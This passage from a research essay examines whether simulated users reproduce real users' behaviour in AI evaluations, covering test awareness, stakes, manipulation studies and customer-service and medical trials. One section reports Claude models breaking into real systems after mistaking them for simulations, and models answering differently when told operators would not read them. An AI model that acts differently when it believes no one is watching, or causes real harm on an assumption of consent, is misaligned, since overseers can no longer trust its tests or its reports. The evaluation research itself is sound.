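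Models sometimes say that they suspect a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which some models did so in 17% to 21% of audits. Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, researchers also show a model an audit next to a real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that the model cannot tell them apart, but in another study the paper cites, the rate was about 5%.

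Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested as a lower limit on its awareness, and its ability to sort transcripts on request as closer to an upper limit. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges favoured whichever transcript came second. The order changed the average realism win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5.

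### Artificial users as a cue

Simulated users are one of the signs by which a model can recognise a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an attempt to make them more realistic in the auditing tool Petri. The researchers gave Petri's auditor a second model that wrote messages in the style of real chatbot users, and ran 50 audits for sycophancy. The win rate for the user's first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if it were indistinguishable from a real one. The win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

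The judge's explanations suggest why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour, such as fluent and detailed writing from someone supposedly in crisis, in 21% of cases before the change and 7% after it. But it still cited the harmful subject matter and the neat way the conversations escalated. More natural wording is therefore not enough to make a simulated user realistic if the user still follows a plan.

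This complicates paired studies, because replacing a simulated user with a participant may change whether the assistant recognises a test. Part of the simulation gap can then come from the assistant's response to being tested, even if the simulator represents people's opinions and needs perfectly. Participants acting out a scripted problem may also look artificial to the assistant, in which case the study would find a small gap and miss the difference from ordinary use.

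### Making tests more realistic

Developers try to remove the avoidable signs of a test. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguishes cues that come from the task, such as unusual access to secrets, from cues that come from the simulated environment, such as implausible users. The task often needs the first kind, so Anthropic concentrated on the second. It added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite, and revised the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes reduced stated suspicion of being tested by a median of 47.3% among Claude models.

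Other methods use material from real deployments. Anthropic researchers found that coding audits became more realistic when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from real coding sessions and compares each audit's win rate with that of the session it continues, to measure how much realism the simulated part loses. Some of the real transcripts used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not mark a transcript as a test.

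Ahlqvist and colleagues spend more computing power on each message. The auditor drafts several versions, a copy of the assistant under test criticises them, and the most realistic version goes into the audit. The win rate rose for all four assistants but stayed well below 50%:

| Assistant | Ordinary audit | Refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
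| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Refinement also changed which faults the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 had refused the blunter requests in the ordinary audits, but it more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. Both Claude models tended to give in to a sympathetic user who objected once. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell, largely because the refined audits no longer contained the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic action. Lower awareness cannot explain all these changes, since the refined audits used different situations. But the changes show that audits in which the simulated user makes crude demands can miss sycophancy that a more typical user would reveal.

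### Mistaking real systems for a test

Assistants can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

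Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation during the incident. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs following only about 1 in 100 of its actions. It was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but what it had been told and what it had already done affected its interpretation.

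Anthropic also replayed key moments with stronger evidence that the systems were real. In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, this evidence raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no clear effect on how often it went ahead. Telling it explicitly that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route. In another incident, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

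One of Anthropic's tests resembles the experiments on anonymity. Researchers interrupted replays of the incident to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It normally acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but the result suggests that a model's answers about its own conduct can depend on who it is told will see them.

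When Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic notes that human messages can reveal a simulation if they read as though a language model wrote them. An unconvincing simulated person can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is, or more dangerous if the assistant would have stopped in a real system.

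Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In the sycophancy audits, the judge sometimes mistook a real conversation for the test, often because of harmful subject matter. An assistant that made the same mistake might treat a real user in distress as part of an evaluation.

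## Stakes: what changes when nothing is at risk

Claude Mythos 5 mistook its surroundings for a simulation in which nothing was at stake. A simulated person never has anything at stake, because it has no time, money, health or reputation to lose. When a simulated pensioner agrees to send a stranger their savings, nobody becomes poorer. An evaluator who wants to know what a real pensioner would do has to find out how much having something to lose affects people's choices, and whether a simulator reproduces that effect when its instructions only describe a loss.

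### Imaginary, small and large sums

In economic experiments, switching from imaginary to real money seems to matter more than raising the real amount. Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005), in *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments*, cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth (1999) that found this across a broad range of games. They also cite a dictator game by Sefton (1992) in which the average gift fell by about half when players divided a real $5 instead of an imaginary $5. *Shall we pay all* reports that without payment, fewer players were strictly selfish and more split the money equally. The effect is not universal, since in *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024), people recruited online gave similar amounts on average under all three payment schemes.

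Levitt and List predict that money usually counts for more as the amount grows, but they concede that the evidence from real sums is "only partially consistent" with this. Their main supporting example is an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, in which the median dictator gave away 40% of $10 but only 20% of $100. Carpenter and colleagues, however, reported no effect of stakes. Only 19 students divided $10 and 21 divided $100. The average gift fell less than the median, from 33% to 25%, and part of that fall came from one student who gave away the whole $10. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.39). Levitt and List also mention Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002), who found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

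Small experiments cannot settle how stake size affects offers. In *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined 31 comparisons covering 3,233 people, all playing for real money. They measured each effect as d, the fall in the average share offered divided by the standard deviation of offers. The second player can reject the offer in the ultimatum game, leaving both players with nothing, but not in the dictator game. The largest stake increase in any of the dictator games was hundredfold, in Bangladesh, where Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) had some players give money and others take it.

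| Comparison | Increase in stakes | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, dictator game | 10 times | 0.33 | −0.29 to 0.96 |
| Cherry and colleagues, dictator game | 4 times | 0.11 | −0.43 to 0.66 |
| Leibbrandt and colleagues, giving | 100 times | 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.72 |
| Leibbrandt and colleagues, taking | 100 times | −0.10 | −0.69 to 0.42 |
| All 18 dictator comparisons | 1.75 to 100 times | 0.145 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
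| All 13 ultimatum comparisons | 2 to 1,000 times | 0.017 | −0.10 to 0.14 |

If offers vary as much as they did in Carpenter's experiment, the average dictator effect is a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share given. Larger increases in stakes tend to have larger effects. The line that best fits the dictator games is

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake ÷ low stake)

This gives 0.10 for a fourfold increase, 0.20 for a tenfold one and 0.44 for a hundredfold one. Carpenter's fall and Cherry's null result are both compatible with it. The slope is uncertain because it depends on 18 comparisons and is significant only on a one-sided test.

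Levitt and List's prediction therefore holds weakly where generosity directly reduces a player's own money. It also holds for people who receive unfair offers in ultimatum games. In a Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth (1998), players were more likely to accept a given low share when the total was large. The prediction fails for those who make the offers, perhaps because even a selfish player has reason to make a fair offer when rejection would cost a lot. Larney and colleagues also cite a study of contributions to a common fund in which stakes made no difference.

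Stakes can also affect how hard people think. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong in *Cognitive Biases*. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 80% of cases, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but people usually overestimate it. Each student answered one set of problems without a bonus and another for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical student's monthly income.

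Students spent about 40% longer on the problems when $130 was at stake but made almost as many mistakes. Between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. Only one of the six tasks, a short test in which the obvious answers are wrong, showed a significant improvement over the small standard bonus. The 68 researchers whom Enke and colleagues surveyed had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter from no pay to the small bonus, and by about a quarter again from the small bonus to the large one.

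For alignment evaluations, these results suggest that a lack of stakes distorts people's choices more than their ability to notice errors. A participant who overlooks a flaw in an assistant's statistics when paid a small fee would probably also overlook it with a month's income at risk. Outside the laboratory, though, that person could ask a friend or an expert, which participants in Nairobi could not do.

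### Stated stakes in a simulator's instructions

An experimenter cannot pay a language model, only describe payment in the prompt, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. A simulator could still, in principle, respond to a described loss as people respond to a real one, because the model's training text describes many people who had something to lose.

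Wang and colleagues had four models divide 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at changing exchange rates, and scored how consistent the choices were. A score of 1 means that one stable preference could explain all the choices. Removing the statement about payment made no substantial difference to any model. Raising the stated stakes made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, less consistent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could hardly have improved, because they already scored between 0.994 and 1. Averages in comparable experiments with people range from 0.86 to 0.98, so these two models were more consistent than people usually are. Even so, all four models passed a statistical test of whether their scores could have come from people.

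In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave away exactly half the money every time. About 36% of people give nothing, according to a meta-analysis by Engel (2011) that Larney and colleagues cite. People also choose equal splits more often when the money is imaginary, so GPT-4o resembled an unpaid participant more than a paid one. Its training to be agreeable could also explain the equal splits.

Models react to the numbers in a prompt, but they don't all react in the same way. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player reduces their own penalty by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers gave each model a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and multiplied every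 penalty by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Standard game theory predicts that this scaling won't change behaviour, but in experiments with people the size of the stakes usually has a modest effect.

| Model | Cooperation across the ten scales | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% to 45.2% | −22.2 points | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% to 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
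| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% to 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% to 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% to 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The persona effect is the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one. It was negative for all five models when the penalties were small, meaning they cooperated more when told to be selfish. Grok mostly betrayed its partner when penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. An evaluator could not correct for such different responses with a single adjustment.

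Han and colleagues ran no human group, and their models were not imitating particular people. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written, such as 0.06 instead of 6. But evaluators build simulated people from similar one-line descriptions, and these results give them little reason to assume that a selfish persona will act selfishly.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly with people, though it changed the payment rules rather than the size of the stakes. In the game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models and compared the answers with those of 108 people from an earlier experiment.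 People typically asked for 17, but most of the models asked for 20 or 19.

In one variation of the game, a player who asked for 20 could also win the bonus if the other asked for 11. People then chose 19 more often, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered exactly as before. Gao and colleagues collected these answers in early 2024, and newer models may do better. A version of GPT-4o they trained on human answers reproduced the human pattern, but they believe it had learned only that data. They also found that the models could recite the instructions of famous games but not of this one. A simulator's success in a well-known game may therefore reflect memory rather than sensitivity to what the players stand to gain.

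The review *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people are less averse to losses than real people and put more weight on immediate rewards. A simulated pensioner with both faults would be too willing to gamble and too easily tempted by a quick profit. If an evaluation used this pensioner to test an AI assistant for financial manipulation, it could overstate how many real people the assistant would deceive.

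### Targets of persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested manipulation on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal using specified manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model for at least five exchanges. They then said whether they would act on their final view in principle, and decided whether to commit money to it.

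The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. An auditor that counts manipulative messages to a simulated user can therefore show that an assistant attempts manipulation, but not how many people it would sway. The researchers regard any effort to bypass a person's reasoning as harmful in itself, so the attempts still matter. Their measure of success is imperfect, since a participant may have changed their mind because of a good argument.

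*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the ranking of models from most to least manipulative did not carry over between tasks. It also found that incentives stated in the prompt did not affect the models' behaviour, which is another sign that describing stakes may have little effect.

Moore and colleagues built a simulated target that behaved more like real people than plainly instructed models did. They also found that the choice of simulated target changed the ranking of the models doing the persuading. If two targets give different rankings, at least one ranking must be wrong for real people. Their human data can help show which. For instance, people changed their views less when GPT-5 relied more on appeals to authority, and the same pattern appeared in 750 earlier debates. A simulated target that is easily swayed by such appeals would fail this test.

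In one experiment, 106 participants discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 changed their ratings significantly more than a control conversation about an unrelated topic did. But participants showed their agreement by moving a slider, which has no real consequences, unlike the decision itself. In this respect, people who only rate their beliefs are closer to simulated targets than to ordinary users, so such a study could find a small simulation gap even if the lab-field gap is large. DeepMind's study reduces this problem by asking participants for money.

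### Dependence and distress

Emotional dependence is harder to simulate than a change of opinion because it consists largely of what a person does between conversations. Someone may begin to talk to an assistant every night and stop calling their friends. A simulated person has no life between conversations, and its history with the assistant is whatever the evaluator writes. The evaluator can describe a user who is already dependent and check whether the assistant encourages them to see other people. This tests how the assistant treats a dependent person, but not whether it makes people dependent.

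When a simulated user writes that they feel hopeless, a clinician can judge whether the assistant's reply was dangerous. If the simulated user then writes that they feel better, the evaluator learns only that the simulator generated this as a plausible next message. The evaluator still doesn't know how the reply would affect a real person, and the short human studies of persuasion cannot fill this gap. Moore's standard conversations had four turns and a ten-minute limit, far too little time for dependence to develop.

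### Checking a simulation of harm

Research ethics limit how much harm a study can expose people to, so the more severe the harm, the stronger the case for simulating it, but the less human evidence there can be that the simulation is accurate.

Low-harm studies with people provide some of this evidence. DeepMind's researchers kept the possible harm small and afterwards explained the experiment to participants with a video and a compulsory quiz. They argue that small harms are worth measuring because they may add up across a society. If an assistant persuaded one user in a thousand to make a poor £10 purchase, 100 million users would lose £1 million in total. For this kind of harm, a low-harm study already measures much of what the evaluator wants to know.

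Such studies can also test ways to protect people from persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants played the part of a language model in training before an AI system tried to persuade them. The exercise multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58, which would lower a 50% persuasion rate to about 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), but it suggests that a simulated target of persuasion also needs a realistic understanding of AI.

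The human data don't cover severe harm, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. They could run a paired study at several low levels of risk and see whether the simulation gap grows, much as Larney and colleagues fitted a line to the dictator games. This method can be unreliable. For a hundredfold increase in stakes, the line gives an effect of 0.44, but the two experiments in Bangladesh that raised stakes by that much found effects of 1.10 and −0.10. Whether players gave or took money mattered more than the trend.

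Economists can afford large stakes by running experiments where wages are low, as Enke and colleagues did. This works only for gains, because a researcher may offer a student a month's income but may not take it away. It is more acceptable to give participants money first and let an assistant talk them out of it, though people often treat a windfall differently from money they have earned.

Records of past use avoid this limit because the influence has already taken place. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses arguments from Change My View, an online forum where people invite challenges to their opinions and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. It shows language models the same arguments and compares their verdicts with these marks. This tests simulated targets against people who were not taking part in an experiment. However, people who ask strangers to change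 their minds are probably more open to persuasion than most, and the forum records their stated opinions rather than their later actions.

Chat records are most useful for checking the simulated user's messages. An evaluator can see whether people in distress write as the simulator does, but the record usually ends before anyone knows what happened to them. It is also hard to separate cause from effect using chat records. If heavy users of an assistant are lonelier than others, the assistant may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Comparing the same users before and after a change to the assistant could help. For example, evaluators could study chats from before, during and after OpenAI's brief release of a sycophantic GPT-4o without exposing anyone to further risk. But that release lasted only a few days, which is too short to reveal slow effects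 such as dependence.

Evaluators can also avoid most of the dilemma by using simulation only to search for failures. If an assistant tells a simulated user with delusions to stop taking their medication, that answer is dangerous even though the user isn't real. To act on this failure, a developer only needs to believe that a real person could send similar messages, which chat records can often confirm.

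This argument applies only to what the assistant writes, not to what happens to the target, because a simulated person's change of mind is not an observed harm. It also gives no assurance about real people when the search finds no failures. A thousand independent simulated conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for conversations with that simulator. A developer who used this result to declare the assistant safe for people in crisis would again be assuming that simulated users behave like real ones.

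## Context: what real users bring to a conversation

Context, another of Levitt and List's five factors, covers the habits, norms, knowledge and circumstances that people bring to a decision. Experimenters write the instructions and set the payments, but they don't control what the instructions remind a participant of.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, show how much this can matter. Field researchers used identical protocols to run the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. In the game, one player offers another a share of a sum, here worth a day or two's wages, and the second player can reject the offer. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more. In industrial societies, average offers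 are usually close to 44%.

Henrich and colleagues think that players made sense of a strange game by likening it to a familiar situation. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and players there often rejected offers of more than half. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the Orma of Kenya recognised the *harambee*, a village collection for schools or roads, and gave 58% of their money.

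This explanation came after the results, but it fits a broader pattern. Two features of a society, its reliance on markets and how much people gain by working together, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. A player's sex, age and relative wealth were not significantly related to offers. A simulated person built from demographic facts alone would therefore have lacked the information that best predicted offers.

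### Context in conversations with an assistant

A user's context can affect a conversation with an assistant more than it can affect an ultimatum game. For example, someone whose laptop will not start can see that the screen is black but does not know that the clicking noise is important. Their goal is vague, because they want the laptop to work but have not decided whether they would pay for a repair. They are impatient because they have a meeting in ten minutes, and they type three words at a time because they are used to search engines. If they have used the same assistant for a year, they may also leave out details they expect it to remember.

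A simulated user's instructions usually state the problem and the goal in full sentences, and the simulator is never in a hurry. Study participants fall between simulated users and real ones. They can be impatient and type badly, but they too have read instructions, and Levitt and List point out that people in a laboratory usually have less experience with the task than people who face it in ordinary life.

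Partial knowledge is especially hard to simulate, because a model playing an ill-informed user still has everything it learned in training. Huang tried to correct this in the GPT-based simulator that had refuted the mistaken belief about black holes its user was supposed to hold, instructing it to use only what the user had shown in the conversation and to react to whether the assistant agreed. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, the simulator then pushed back 41.3% of the time, down from 56.6% but still far above the roughly 12% among real users. When the assistant wrongly challenged the user, the rate of pushback hardly changed.

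### People and simulators on the same customer-service tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest paired study of simulated users on τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate batches of participants each covered every task, giving 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. In the main comparison, the assistant was always GPT-5.2.

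GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier but does not have the order number. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, explained that it could not remember the order number, and finished in three messages. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, had to try again after an authentication error, and was unsure which order it was. That conversation took eight messages.

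Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people. GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another approach, while people tended to complain or repeat themselves.

The *User-Sim Index* combines such differences into a score from 0 to 100. If a behaviour appears at rate m with the simulator and rate h with people, its score is

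100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h)

Identical rates score 100. GPT-4o's rate of short messages scores only 6.7, and its politeness scores 47.6. Zhou and colleagues average these scores within four groups: communication style (D1), how the user gives information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). The index is then

[D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − calibration error) + ratings] / 6

with the calibration error written as a fraction. "Ratings" measures how closely a model's verdicts on the conversations match those of the participants.

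| | One batch of people against another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Calibration error (points) | 8.1 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, but GPT-4o had a smaller calibration error. GPT-4o's error was almost as small as the difference between two batches of real people, partly because each batch had only one conversation per task, so the batches differed a good deal by chance. A higher index therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate of how often an assistant will succeed. An evaluator who needs that estimate should look at the calibration error, while one who wants to know how an assistant handles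 curt customers should look at communication style.

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating when the assistant makes mistakes. This is plausible, but the main comparison does not show which differences in behaviour raise the success rate. A smaller experiment on 50 tasks suggests the connection is not simple. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

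| | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

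With the revised prompt, the simulator's politeness and the pace at which it gave information were closer to those of real people. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often, when the earlier rate had been about right, and it used less emotional language even though the prompt asked for frustration. The calibration error grew by 11 points. The test covered only 50 tasks and one simulator, so a better prompt may exist, but correcting the most obvious faults can make the overall result worse.

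*RealUserSim* (2026) gave simulators behavioural profiles drawn from real chatbot conversations. The simulators' match with real users rose from 24.2% to 45.3%, but assistants' success on a version of the same benchmark fell by only about 3%.

The four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study, which other developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, erred in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with each of them than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following a complicated role. One simulator, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. An assistant will fail more often when the simulated customer confuses the two roles, so a low success rate is no better evidence of realism than a high one.

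The human success rate of 63.6% is the share of tasks that a program marked as successful after checking the shop's or airline's database, not the share of people who got what they wanted. In 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures, the participant thought the task had succeeded. Participants could not see the database, so some of them were probably wrong, but others may have reached an acceptable outcome that the program did not count as a success. The program applied the same rule to simulated customers, so the comparison between them and the human participants is still fair.

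The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which a participant played the role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject conversations with terse or confused participants, the remaining participants would resemble simulators more than people in general do.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied a task in which misunderstandings could be dangerous. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these scenarios, choose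 a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In a third test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model in 100 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
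|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used their own methods chose the right response about as often as those with a model, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The simulation could not have shown this because it had no simulated patients searching the web. Users' context includes what they would do without an assistant, and an evaluator has to know that to find out whether the assistant helps.

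The exchange broke down in two places. People often left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Two participants with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started, so the omission was only partly the participant's fault.

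The second breakdown came after the model had given a useful answer. The three models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people then named one only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

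Simulated patients did better than people on average, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. In choosing a response, where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The margins of error are wide, with only ten scenarios per model, but even the most favourable values within them fall well short of a one-to-one match. The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

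The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Better medical knowledge alone would not help much, because the models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when given the whole scenario.

### Acting out someone else's problem

Participants in both studies were playing a role. The τ-bench customers did not own the air purifier in their scenario, and the people in the medical trial did not have the headache in theirs. The studies therefore measure the simulation gap but not the lab-field gap.

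It is unclear whether role-play makes the results look better or worse than they would with real patients. A participant with a page of symptoms can copy them out, which a frightened patient cannot do. But a real patient can say exactly where it hurts, while the participant knows only what is on the page. Real patients also have more reason to keep asking until they understand the answer. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed in these.

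Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, makes the more basic objection that researchers who tell a participant to book a flight have already decided that the person wants one. A real customer can lose interest, stall and leave, and this is often the outcome that matters for an assistant that sells or persuades. Adding participants would not help, because they would all be given the same goal.

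### Evidence from real conversations

Records of real use come from people with their own goals, although comparing them with simulated conversations measures only the two gaps combined.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared real users with seven simulators attempting the same tasks. The 1,000 real conversations came from two public collections and covered 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompts alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. Those six also praised the assistant more, expressed more joy and revealed more about their supposed lives. When the researchers replaced a generic persona with a detailed one, all three models tested this way differed even more from real users in how much they disclosed. The seventh simulator, trained on real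 users' messages, was closer to them on most measures.

These differences probably understate how impatient people are. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations in which the user stayed with one task for at least four messages, which excluded anyone who gave up after the first bad answer. In the chatbot logs that Huang studied, real users were slightly more likely to leave after the assistant challenged them, whereas simulators rarely left at all. Between 6% and 10% of the real users who replied changed the subject. No simulator did, although the simulators' prompt may have discouraged it.

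Other kinds of use show similar gaps. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing. It found a large gap, which narrowed when the researchers combined simulators that behaved differently. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and the two groups' queries almost never retrieved the same passages. The researchers tried several prompts, including one with examples of real messages, but a classifier given one real and one simulated session could still have picked out the real one at least 85% of the time.

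Few logs show what users went on to do, but Chen's data show whether customers paid. The data come from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent talks to parents on behalf of their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations with real customers, 793 ended in a payment. For 374 of them, Chen gave a simulator the customer's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

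The simulator's messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who later paid and 0.40 points too keen for those who did not. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked about the price. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The average error almost disappeared, but the simulator was still 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers and now 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the new instructions only moved the error from one group to the other.

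The pattern that remained after the change of instructions is not evidence that the instructions failed, because a good simulator would leave the same pattern. Two customers can have identical conversations until one writes "busy" and leaves while the other asks the price and buys. Since nothing earlier in the conversation distinguishes them, even a perfect simulator could do no better than produce each reply half the time. Its replies would then look too keen compared with the first customer's and too reluctant compared with the second's.

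Another of Chen's results does not depend on who later paid, so it avoids this problem. After the sales agent made a pitch, 45.3% of real customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of the original simulator's. After a neutral question, the two rates were almost the same. A developer who tested sales techniques on this simulator would therefore overrate the pitch in particular. Chen's results come from one company and one culture, and a language model assigned all the labels, but the customers were deciding whether to spend their own money.

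### Recruited callers and real ones

The clearest direct measurements of the gap between lab and field long predate today's assistants. They come from Let's Go, an automated telephone service that gave Pittsburgh bus times after the transport authority's staff had left for the day.

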